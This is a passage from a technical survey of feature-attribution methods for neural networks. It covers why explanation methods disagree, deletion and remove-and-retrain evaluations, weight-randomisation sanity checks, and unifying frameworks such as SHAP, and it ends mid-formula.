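For news sentences, the comparison covered the top 11 words, a quarter of the average sentence length. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but random rankings of 44 words would average only about 0.02. Feature agreement between the gradient and gradient times input was 0.61. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were between 0.4 and 0.6, and KernelSHAP's were between 0.2 and 0.4.

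The photographs produced both the strongest and the weakest agreement. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of a picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues infer that the size of the features affects agreement. It may well, but the two comparisons also used different methods, and LIME and KernelSHAP are similar in that both remove segments and record the output.

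Krishna and colleagues' results support the claim that agreement depends heavily on the pair of methods and the kind of data. Sarpong and Commey make a stronger claim, summarising the study as finding a median rank correlation below 0.5 across six methods and four tasks. Krishna and colleagues state no such median in their text, and it would be hard to interpret because it would pool values from 0.001 to 0.90 for features as different as a pixel and a criminal record.

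### What people do when explanations conflict

Of the 25 data scientists in the interviews, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. To see how people resolve such disagreements, Krishna and colleagues ran a second study with 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. Participants judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of the responses. According to the appendix, for each pair of methods the researchers had picked the defendant on whom the two rankings correlated best, so a typical defendant would probably have produced more disagreement.

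When participants saw a conflict, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option and gradient times input 7.0% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or publication date, another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. In 38% of cases, participants answered that it depends.

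The paper's most quoted figure is that 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule or no idea how to resolve disagreements. It comes from the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work. Half had personal rules, such as preferring methods with well-documented software, and 36% had no way of deciding. The other two participants (14%) used some measure of faithfulness. The sample is small, but nothing in it suggests that people are failing to follow a good procedure that already exists.

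*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making the amount of disagreement between explanations a setting that developers control when they train the model. This could produce models that are simpler to explain, but it can't show which method was right about the original model, because it replaces that model.

### When different answers are both right

Attribution methods that measure different things should give different results. One data scientist told Krishna and colleagues about a bankruptcy that counted towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another, and called this "a clear disagreement", but both explanations could be correct. Suppose an approval score rises by 2 points for every $10,000 of income, and an applicant earns $30,000 when the average is $50,000. One method could correctly report a slope of +2 for income, because earning more would raise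 the score. Another could correctly report a contribution of −4, because the applicant's score is 4 points lower than it would be with an average income.

The reply is persuasive, and it explains the clearest pattern in the COMPAS results. But it doesn't excuse a bank that picks whichever explanation it likes. The applicant asked one question, and at most one of these numbers can be the answer. If the bank presents the slope as the reason for the refusal, it has made a mistake, even though the software calculated the slope correctly.

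If two programs are supposed to compute the same quantity, for the same output and with the same baseline, but their results disagree, at least one result is wrong. Most published comparisons do not meet these conditions, but a check against exact Shapley values does. A COMPAS model with seven features has only 128 combinations of present and absent features, so anyone can calculate its exact Shapley values and compare an approximation with them. If the two differ by more than the expected sampling error, the approximation is faulty.

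Comparing two methods can still be informative if they differ in only one choice, such as the baseline or the way of perturbing the input. The difference between their attributions then shows how much the explanation depends on that choice.

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace disagreement to two such choices: how a method divides interactions, and whether it takes correlations between features into account when it removes some of them. (These are the only sources in their framework because they define disagreement that way. Slopes are outside it.) They illustrate the first with the model

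```
f = 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4
```

where x1 averages zero and x2 is 1 or −1 with equal probability. At x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, the effect of x1 is 0 if we know only x1 and average over the rest, and 6 if we add x1 after everything else. The Shapley value splits the interaction and gives 3. But among inputs with x2 = 1 the interaction is just 3·x1, and all three ways of measuring the effect give 6.

GRANITE searches for such regions automatically by repeatedly splitting the data on whichever feature reduces the disagreement most. For three kinds of model that predict hourly bicycle rentals from ten features, including the weather, it split on the hour and on whether the day was a working day. These splits make sense because rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. After three rounds of splitting, 3 to 6% of the disagreement over interactions and 2 to 16% of the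 disagreement over correlations remained.

Because each region has its own baseline, this agreement covers only changes within a region. If we compare an input only with others that have x2 = 1, for instance, x2 gets no credit. In the example network, the output is 2·x2 − 1 wherever x1 is greater than x2 and their sum exceeds 1. With a baseline from that region, such as (3, 1/2), occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all give (0, 1) for the input (2, 1). Here x1 gets no credit because it doesn't affect the output within the region. But removing x1 moves the input out of the region, and the output rises to 3.

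### One method with five replacements

Changing only a method's settings can produce conflicting explanations. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, tested this on a network that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images. They replaced one patch of the image at a time and measured how far the probability of water fell in the rest of the area the network had marked as water. They tried patches 8, 32 and 128 pixels across, segments that followed the shapes in the image, and five kinds of replacement. Larger patches got larger scores, and each score combined the effects of everything inside the patch.

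The replacement could reverse the sign. In one group of images, mostly wide rivers, three of the replacements gave these results:

| Replacement for the patch | Water patches | Land patches |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value in the data | mostly positive | mostly positive |
| Average land value | positive | negative |
| The patch's own pixels, shuffled | negative | positive |

Water looks dark on radar, so replacing a patch of land with the lowest value makes it resemble water. Shuffling a patch keeps its brightness but destroys its edges, and the resulting maps mainly highlighted shorelines. Each row accurately records how the network responded to one way of altering the image, but not how important a patch is in general. The results come from one network and one collection of about 450 images, but there is no obvious reason why other networks would behave differently.

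### Removing the important pixels

If explanations conflict, it is natural to want a test that picks the best one. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, proposed the standard one. It takes a heatmap's most relevant regions, perturbs them one after another in order of relevance, and records how fast the class score falls. A faster fall means a better heatmap. On three large collections of photographs, LRP beat the gradient and the deconvnet. (Several of the researchers had helped invent LRP, although they used its original settings without tuning them.)

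The test uses only the order of the regions. In the example network, the z⁺ version of LRP (α = 1, β = 0) ranks x1 first. Setting x1 to zero raises the output from 1 to 3, so the test correctly marks this attribution as poor. Guided backpropagation ties the two features. The other ten rows of the earlier comparison all rank x2 first, so they get identical results, with the output going from 1 to −1 and then to 0, even though their scores for x1 range from −2 to 2/3.

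The main confound in deletion tests is that the altered pictures are unfamiliar to the network, an objection Sundararajan and colleagues raised. Schlegel and Hänsch met a version of this problem when they deleted regions by adding random noise, because the network took the noisy regions for water whatever had been there before. They switched to painting water over with the average land value and land with the average water value. Maps that ranked water first then did best. In images with wide rivers, replacing 30% of the regions in the order these maps gave lowered the measure of how well the network found water to about 0.3. But painting over the water removes what the network is supposed to find, so the test was almost bound to favour these maps. Schlegel and Hänsch concede that the shuffling maps may have done well for the wrong reason.

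### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with unfamiliar pictures by retraining. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the top-ranked pixels from every picture, trains a new network on the altered pictures and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on pictures with gaps, a drop in accuracy means that the deleted pixels contained information it could not find elsewhere. They repeated the training five times for each method and each amount of deletion. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used three repeats, eight methods and five amounts, which comes to 120 training runs, and kept to the small pictures of CIFAR-10 because retraining takes a lot of computation.

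Retraining introduces its own confound because it measures the accuracy of new networks, not of the one that the attribution explains. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR is therefore more a test of whether a method finds the dataset's key features. Suppose a network classifies film reviews by the word "superb" and ignores "excellent", and the two words always occur together. An attribution that gives all the credit to "superb" is correct. If we delete "superb" and retrain, the new network learns to use "excellent" and its accuracy stays the same, so the attribution appears worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed.

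Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR also favours blurry maps. They altered finished attribution maps without consulting the model or the data, which can't add any information about the model, yet this often improved the ROAR score. They found the same preference on three sets of pictures and in a variant of the test called ROAD. Earlier, in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps did slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own method, but the gap closed when the researchers smoothed their own method's maps. A plausible reason for the preference is that a network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing patch.

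Integrated Gradients does poorly on some tests and well on others. In the 2021 experiment on CIFAR-10, new networks kept their original accuracy until 70% of the pixels it ranked highest were gone. The 2019 paper also found that it did poorly on ROAR, and concluded that satisfying axioms is not enough. But when Ancona and colleagues removed large groups of pixels without retraining, Integrated Gradients was among the better predictors of the change in output. These results are compatible because tests with retraining measure what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, while tests without it measure how the original network responds. Neither kind of test establishes whether the method is good at attribution in general.

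### Testing the tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) sets out ways to check whether such metrics are consistent. One is to compute several metrics on the same maps and see whether their scores rise and fall together, as they should if they all measure faithfulness. Another is to see whether different methods score well on the same pictures. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) also checks whether different pictures lead to the same ranking of methods, using a test adapted from earlier work. It notes that a metric must be reliable to be valid.

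The comparison across methods is less convincing than the other two. If Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients measure different things, they may well succeed on different pictures, and that would not be a flaw in the metric. The check on rankings matters more in practice, because a metric that ranks one method higher on one photograph and another higher on the next can't support a general recommendation.

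Researchers can test attributions in language models by intervening on the model directly. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Arora and colleagues used to evaluate their method, scores attributions to a model's internal parts, mainly its attention heads and the MLP blocks between the attention layers, so its scores are not direct evidence about input features. Each test uses a pair of inputs that call for different answers. It keeps the top-ranked parts as they are on the first input, gives all the others the activity they have on the second, and measures how much of the model's preference for the original answer remains. The main score averages this over ten sizes of the kept group, across 12 combinations of tasks and models.

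Matryoshka Attribution, which learns its ranking by training on such replacements, leads the benchmark with 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The more successful of the other methods, including direct intervention and AttnLRP, ranked the parts in much the same way. The gradient-based methods that did badly agreed with them about attention heads and disagreed about MLP blocks. Here disagreement does look like error, because there is a common task and some methods fail at it. (The similarity among the successful methods is weaker evidence than it looks, since any methods that pass the same test must have something in common.)

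The ranking of methods depends on how the interventions are scored. Arora and colleagues criticise the main score because large groups dominate it and a random order still scores about 0.25. They propose another score, compactness, which measures how well a method finds small groups that preserve the right answer. Two methods that learn which parts to switch off did well on the main score but fell below gradient times input on compactness. For some kinds of internal part, Integrated Gradients slightly outperformed Matryoshka Attribution.

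### Different models for the same decision

In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) varied the model instead of the attribution method, training four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets. The study compared the models' Shapley values on cases where all five made the same prediction. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and logistic regression. For COMPAS defendants whom both models rated high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions in one model and age in the other.

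He attributes the gap to the type of model, since trees can represent interactions and linear models cannot. That is reasonable, but some of the evidence is weaker than he suggests. The models were not equally accurate: logistic regression averaged 79.2% and the best tree ensemble 82.7%. He also used one program to compute Shapley values for the trees and another for logistic regression, so the method partly changed along with the model. When he repeated the comparison with LIME on five datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. (His own explanation is that LIME approximates every model by a linear one.)

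In the experiment he regards as central, two copies of a tree ensemble, trained with different random seeds, had a correlation of 1.000. He concludes that randomness in training explains none of the disagreement. But with default settings this software makes no random choices during training, so the copies may have been identical. Neural networks, which do depend on the seed, had an average correlation of only 0.55 with each other.

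These disagreements do not show that any attribution was wrong. A second model, g = x1 − x2, returns 1 at (2, 1), as the example network does. With a zero baseline, its Shapley values are (2, −1), while those of the example network are (−3/2, 5/2). Both are correct, because the models compute different functions that give the same output at this input, and a faithful method has to reflect that difference.

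Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlations between several such models and withholding the explanation if the average is below 0.5. That seems the wrong remedy for a defendant who wants to know why the court's software rated him high-risk, because only one model produced the rating and he is entitled to an explanation of that one. The average is more useful to a criminologist who hopes to learn from the model what leads people to reoffend. If the explanations of equally good models differ, the data are not enough to answer that question, even if each explanation is faithful to its model.

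## Attribution maps that barely depend on what the network learned

A faithful method should generally give different attributions to networks that compute different functions. Researchers can therefore test a method without ground truth by damaging a trained network and checking whether its attribution maps change.

1. A map that explains a trained network's prediction has to depend on the weights the network learned.
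2. With some methods, the map hardly changes when random numbers replace those weights.
3. So these methods do not explain the network's predictions.

The critics discussed below dispute the second step, which depends on how we measure change, and an unstated assumption behind the third, that randomising the weights alters what a faithful map ought to show. None of them rejects the first step.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

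In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran the test in three ways. One was cascading randomisation, in which they gave the output layer random weights, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the layer nearest the pixels. Another randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained, to find out which layers a map depends on.

In the third version, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network can only memorise the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new pictures. If a method gives the same map for a CT scan whether the network was trained on real or randomly assigned diagnoses, the map can't explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

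"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used Inception v3, whose weights it randomised in 17 stages, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. It compared the maps by the rank correlation of their pixel scores, with and without the signs. For the photographs, it added two measures of visual similarity. One, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the average, variation and covariation of small patches.

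The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its product with Grad-CAM failed. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients had mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, but the signed rank correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

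Part of the result for guided backpropagation came from a bug in the 2018 code, which Sixt and colleagues confirmed. The bug kept the maps identical even when the early layers were random. In their own version, the maps change when the early layers are random but stay the same when only the last layer is random.

### Maps that look like edge detection

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image, using no network and no training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with attribution maps for three photographs, and some of the maps looked strikingly similar, especially those from guided backpropagation. A bird's edges lie on the bird, so a map that highlights them will convince a person who expects the network to have relied on the bird. The same person could easily accept an Integrated Gradients map from a network trained on shuffled labels.

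They explained the edges with a network that has a single 3-by-3 filter w, a ReLU at each position, and an output that adds everything up. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

```
∂S/∂x_ij = Σ_k,l  a_(i+k, j+l) · w_kl      (k and l run from −1 to 1)
```

where a is 1 at positions where the ReLU is on and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly lit region the neighbouring ReLUs are all on or all off, so the gradient is the same from pixel to pixel. At an edge the pattern changes, and the gradient changes with it. The edge therefore appears in the map even if the filter is random, and this happens with the plain gradient, a method that passed the test.

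Another reason gradient times input resembles the picture is that it multiplies the gradient by the picture itself. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradient with random numbers, the picture's structure still dominated the result, especially in pictures that are mostly black.

### Signs and black pixels

An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, made the broader claim that networks with random weights produce explanations similar to those of trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended Integrated Gradients in a note about the paper, disputing its measurements.

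Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten digit are black. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each of them a score of zero in every network, and these shared zeros raise the rank correlation between maps. If 80% of the scores are zero in both maps and the other scores are unrelated positive numbers, the rank correlation is still about 0.98.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the trained and randomised networks' attribution maps dropped to about 0.4. Even the remaining correlation had little to do with the weights. They multiplied a digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers, and the absolute values of the two products had an average correlation of 0.42 because both contain the same digit. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero.

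This objection to the second step succeeds for the numerical scores, since the scores from Integrated Gradients do depend on the learned weights. It is less successful for the heatmaps people usually look at, because a heatmap of absolute values discards the part of the attribution that changed. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that visualisation needed more work, and they did not claim to have shown that the method is trustworthy.

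### Pictures with only one thing in them

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raised a different problem. When a handwritten digit is the only thing in an image, a map for a trained network should highlight it, and a map for a random network may reasonably do so too, because there is nothing else to respond to. The two maps then look alike whether or not the method depends on the weights. ImageNet photographs may cause the same problem because they often show one object in the centre.

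They argued that the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the network learns and which pictures the researchers test. They proposed considering all the tasks in which a picture could occur, and designed some for which the right map was known. In one, they erased the lower half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and always took the label from a fixed group of classes that included the espresso. A network has to ignore the baboon to do well, and theirs reached an accuracy of about 77%.

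Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks. It highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random network. The plain gradient did the same, so Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason in this test to prefer one method to the other.

They refuted the strong claim that guided backpropagation's maps do not depend on what a network has learned. But they compared fully trained networks with fully random ones, so the lower layers alone could account for the difference if those layers had learned to respond to coffee cups and not to baboons. Nie and colleagues had already found this pattern in partly trained versions of VGG-16. The narrower claim, that the maps do not depend on the later layers, could therefore still be true.

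Yona and Greenfeld accept the first step of the argument but worry that it sets too low a standard, because a method only has to depend somewhat on the weights to pass.

### How positive rules lose the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found that many methods besides guided backpropagation also failed, and they explained why for a large group of them. This group includes the purely positive LRP rule (α = 1, β = 0), in which each layer's step is a matrix with no negative entries.

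Here are three such matrices for a network with two units in every layer. Each column shows how one unit divides its relevance between the two units below. A3 passes relevance down from the two class scores, and A1 passes it to the two pixels.

```
A1 = | 0.8  0.3 |     A2 = | 0.6  0.2 |     A3 = | 0.7  0.4 |
     | 0.2  0.7 |          | 0.4  0.8 |          | 0.3  0.6 |

A1·A2 = | 0.60  0.40 |     A1·A2·A3 = | 0.54  0.48 |
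        | 0.40  0.60 |                | 0.46  0.52 |
```

The columns of the last product are the maps for the two classes, (0.54, 0.46) and (0.48, 0.52). The columns of A1 are far apart, but each further layer brings them closer together. Every column adds up to 1 at every stage, so the rule conserves relevance even as the difference between the classes shrinks.

The columns converge because each column of a product is a mixture of the columns of the first matrix, with positive weights, and a mixture lies somewhere between its ingredients. Sixt and colleagues picture the columns of A1 as the sides of a cone. Multiplying by another positive matrix gives a narrower cone inside it, and in the limit the cone shrinks to a line. The product then has rank one, which means that all its columns are multiples of a single vector c:

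```
C = c·γᵀ,   so   C·v = (γᵀ·v) · c   for every v
```

The vector v is the relevance arriving from the later layers. The result always points along c, and v can change only its size and sign. Rescaling the heatmap for display then removes the effect on size. The map still depends on the picture and the lower layers, which determine c.

The theorem applies to an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that converges to a limit, provided that no column of the limit is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Real networks have a finite number of layers, so it matters in practice how fast the product of the matrices converges. Convergence was exponential in simulations, but it is slower in convolutional layers, where each unit passes relevance only to a small neighbourhood.

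Sixt and colleagues measured this in real networks by sending two random sets of relevance backward from the same layer and calculating how closely their directions agreed in lower layers, on a scale where 1 means identical. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, every modified backward rule they tested reached at least 0.99, except DeepLIFT and the version of LRP that equals gradient times input. In a network of only six layers, the median for the purely positive rule was above 0.999999.

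The example network shows the beginning of the effect. At (2, 1), the purely positive rule divides h1's relevance between x1 and x2 as (2/3, 1/3) and gives all of h2's to x1. x1 therefore receives at least two thirds of the total, however the relevance is split between h1 and h2. The rule will still rank x1 first if we change the output weights, as long as h1 or h2 has a positive weight. The gradient, by contrast, is (v1 + v2, v1 − v2) for output weights v1 and v2 on the two active units, so it can point in any direction.

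### Which methods escape

Negative numbers prevent the collapse. Suppose that we replace A2 in the example with a matrix whose columns still add up to 1 but contain negative entries:

```
B = |  2  −1 |     A1·B·A3 = | 0.85  0.40 |
    | −1   2 |               | 0.15  0.60 |
```

Now the maps for the two classes are clearly different. The gradient uses the signed weights in this way, so it does not converge. Neither do gradient times input, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. Occlusion and the Shapley value use only outputs, so they have no backward pass that could converge.

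DeepLIFT avoids this convergence even though it tracks positive and negative relevance separately. Its rule for linear layers lets a negative weight turn one kind into the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged like the rest, which is good evidence that the lack of mixing causes the convergence.

Allowing some negative relevance does not always prevent convergence. LRP still converged with α = 2 and β = −1, a common setting. Much larger values weakened the convergence but made the maps noisy. Some LRP users apply the epsilon rule to the final dense layers and a positive rule to the convolutional ones. With this combination on VGG-16, the later layers could make whole regions of the map brighter or darker but could not change which details appeared within them.

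PatternNet converges for a different reason. The direction it learns for each unit tilts towards the direction in which the data vary most, so the directions within a layer are similar. Sixt and colleagues measured convergence for PatternAttribution but did not prove it.

The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation either, because its extra ReLU makes the backward pass non-linear. Nie and colleagues cover this case by proving that guided backpropagation recovers the image, and Zheng and colleagues offer a single account of guided backpropagation and several LRP rules.

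The most damaging result came from a network with its trained weights intact. For a picture containing a cat and a dog, the purely positive rule gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Sixt and colleagues suggest that people overlooked such failures because pictures in the standard data sets usually show one kind of object, so a map that highlights the object looks right for whatever class it is supposed to explain. They also allow that the failure may not matter in some applications, such as brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where local low-level features may be enough to predict the disease.

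### When a faithful map should stay the same

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began from a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than the gradient when the researchers randomised the network. But they did better in a version of Samek and colleagues' deletion test that blurs the highest-scoring patches. (Several of the researchers had helped to invent LRP.)

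They gave two kinds of reason for the conflict. The first is that the randomisation test favours noisy maps. SSIM includes a factor that measures how much two patches vary together, which is close to zero for unrelated noise. A program that ignored the network and returned random numbers would therefore get nearly the best possible result. Gradient maps are noisy, so this may explain some of their success in the test.

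The second is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour as it was, for three reasons:

- If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can respond to it either. A faithful map has to leave the lake blank before and after.
- In ResNet-34, skip connections carry activity past each block of weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer, the new scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the old ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar.
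- Strongly active units tend to remain important under random weights. If one unit's activity is ten times another's, and the stronger unit happens to get a positive weight, the weaker one will contribute more only about 3% of the time.

These points undermine the assumption that a faithful map must change completely when the parameters are randomised, so the amount of change is a poor way to rank methods. Binder and colleagues do not dispute that changing a model's parameters should change its explanations, but they would use the test only to decide whether randomisation has any effect on the explanation.

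Their argument doesn't justify the purely positive rules. It explains why two maps might resemble each other after the network has been damaged, but the similar maps for the cat and the spaniel come from the same undamaged network. Success in the blurring test doesn't justify these rules either. In a photograph with a single object, blurring the object lowers the score for the correct class, so a map that highlights the object does well even if it would look the same for every other class.

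### Revised tests

Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) uses sampling to reduce the influence of noise. Efficient MPRT replaces the similarity measure with a check on whether the explanation becomes more complex when the whole network is randomised. This avoids the problem with SSIM but assumes that a random network must have a more complex explanation than a trained one, which isn't obvious.

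*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the results of randomisation tests also depend on how the random weights are drawn. In its experiments, all the methods that leave the gradient unmodified were sensitive to the weights. So was DeepLIFT, as Sixt and colleagues also found.

A review of evaluation methods, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), describes sensitivity to the parameters as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. Researchers don't always observe this distinction. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises a new image classifier from the deepest layers down, finds that the maps before and after have little in common, and takes this to suggest that the maps show what the model sees. The result rules out an edge detector, but random noise would also have passed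 the test.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks have the same weakness. For attribution, it cites the 2018 experiments. It also cites findings that other methods, too, have produced plausible explanations of random networks. These include probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's internal activity, and circuit discovery, which looks for the part of a network responsible for a behaviour.

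The proposed remedy is a statistical test. Researchers choose a number T that measures how well the explanation fits, then run the same analysis on B random versions of the network:

```
p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1)
```

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value just below 0.05. The paper applies this test to probes. For sentiment in film reviews, probes on every layer of a trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random versions. The other layers may well contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is already in the word vectors that the network starts from.

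Comparison with random networks does not solve what the paper regards as the deeper problem, which is that several incompatible explanations may fit a network equally well. One of its examples for attribution is that people can alter a picture so that the map changes arbitrarily while the output stays the same. This example is weaker than it looks because the altered picture is a different input, and two inputs with the same output can have different correct attributions.

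For attribution, the paper suggests that T could be the correlation between the scores and the effects of actual interventions. Occlusion exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, in a random network as well as in a trained one. If those removals are the interventions, T is 1 for every network, so p is 1, which is the worst possible result even though occlusion made no mistakes.

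The comparison suits probes because claims based on probes are usually about what a network has learned, and a random network has learned nothing. But a random network still computes a function, and an attribution can be right or wrong about that function. The example network was never trained, but it has exact Shapley values of (−3/2, 5/2) at (2, 1).

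## Proposals for a shared account, and what they leave undecided

The example network's Shapley values are exact, but they are the right attribution only if one accepts Shapley's way of dividing credit. Since 2017, several papers have described a form that many attribution methods share, partly in the hope that it would also show which method to use.

### Explanations as sums

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They observed that six methods (LIME, DeepLIFT, LRP and three earlier ways of estimating Shapley values) all replace the network, for one input, with a simple sum:

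```
g(z) = φ0 + φ1·z1 + … + φn·zn      (z_i is 1 if feature i is present, 0 if absent)
```

They called these additive feature attribution methods and proposed three properties that the scores φ should have. *Local accuracy* means that the sum matches the network's output when every feature is present, which is the same as completeness. *Missingness* means that an absent feature gets a score of zero. *Consistency* means that if adding a feature raises one model's output at least as much as another's, whichever other features are present, then the feature's score must be at least as high in the first model as in the second. They proved that only the Shapley value has all three properties.

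The proof is sound, but consistency is a stronger demand than it looks. Suppose that adding a feature always has the same effect in two models. Then neither model may give it the lower score, so the scores must be equal. An attribution can therefore depend only on outputs with each feature fully on or fully off. Here is a model that matches the example network in this respect:

```
p = −x1/2 + 3·x2 − x1·x2/2
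```

At (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1), p returns 0, −1, 3 and 1, as the example network does. The Shapley value gives both models (−3/2, 5/2). Integrated Gradients gives (−3/2, 5/2) for p and (−2/3, 5/3) for the network, because the two behave differently between those points. Whether this difference is a defect depends on the feature. A word is either in a sentence or not, but an income can be halfway between the baseline and its actual value, and someone may want the explanation to reflect how the model behaves at such intermediate values.

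The theorem also requires a prior definition of what the network returns when a feature is absent. Lundberg and Lee chose the expected output given the features still present, then simplified it by assuming the features are independent. When features are correlated, the original and simplified definitions give different Shapley values.

The framework did produce a practical result about LIME, which finds its scores by weighted regression. With n features, of which s are present, Lundberg and Lee showed that the weight

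```
(n − 1) / ( C(n, s) · s · (n − s) )      (C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from n)
```

makes the regression return Shapley values. The weight is infinite when all the features are present or all are absent, so the sum has to match the network there. For the example network, this requires φ0 = 0 and φ1 + φ2 = 1. The best fit to the other two outputs, −1 and 3, is (−3/2, 5/2), which misses each of them by 1/2. LIME's usual weights generally give something else.

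### Explanations by removal

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) gives a common framework for 26 methods based on removing features. Each method is defined by three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to explain (such as one prediction, or the error over a whole data set), and how to summarise the effects of the removals. Occlusion and the Shapley value can share the first two choices and differ only in the third.

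The framework makes it easy to see what a comparison between two methods is testing. It leaves out methods that remove nothing, such as the gradient and LRP. It also allows many combinations and gives no basis for choosing among them.

### Explanations as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, brought gradients and removals together. In their account, every explanation is a simple model, usually a linear one, fitted to the network in some neighbourhood of the input. A method has to choose the neighbourhood and what the fit should match, which can be the network's outputs or its slopes. Eight methods fit this description:

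| Neighbourhood | Fit to | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Input plus random noise | outputs | C-LIME (a version of LIME for continuous features) |
| Input plus random noise | slopes | SmoothGrad; the gradient, as the noise shrinks to nothing |
| Input shrunk towards zero | slopes | Integrated Gradients; gradient times input, as the shrinking becomes negligible |
| Input with features switched off | outputs | LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion |

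The paper's no-free-lunch theorem limits how far such a fit can extend. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any model of the simple kind can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least d. This follows almost directly from the definition of d, but people looking at a heatmap can easily forget it.

The example network shows the trade-off. Near (2, 1) its output is exactly 2·x2 − 1, so a fit to the gradient is perfect there, but at (0, 1) that formula predicts 1 while the network returns 3. The KernelSHAP fit is never off by more than 1/2 when features are switched on and off. However, its prediction falls by 3/4 for each unit of x1, while the network's output near (2, 1) doesn't depend on x1.

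Han and colleagues propose choosing a method whose explanation would recover the network exactly if the network were as simple as the models used to explain it. This criterion favours methods that add noise when features are continuous and methods that switch features off when they are binary.

This is a reasonable test of a fitting procedure. But for the investment model, which is already linear with continuous inputs, the recommended methods return the slopes, 1.05 and 10. An investor who wants to know where the $115,000 came from needs the contributions instead. The recommendation assumes that an explanation should describe the model's coefficients, which is the point in dispute.

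### Taylor interactions

Deng and colleagues developed the most ambitious of these proposals in several versions between 2020 and 2024. They also make the complaint about heuristics most directly, writing in 2023 that the field had no shared perspective for checking whether attribution methods are correct, or at least for describing mathematically what they do. Their proposal covers fourteen methods, while earlier unifications had covered between four and six by their count.

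They start from a Taylor expansion, which writes a smooth function as a sum of terms around a chosen point. Each term is a coefficient multiplied by powers of the features' distances from that point, which in the 2023 version is the baseline b. Some terms contain only one feature. Added together, the terms that contain only feature i form its *independent effect* ψ(i), the change in output when that feature alone moves from its baseline value to its actual value. Other terms contain several features and disappear if any one of them is at its baseline. The terms containing exactly the features in a set S add up to the *interaction effect* J(S). The output then splits into

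```
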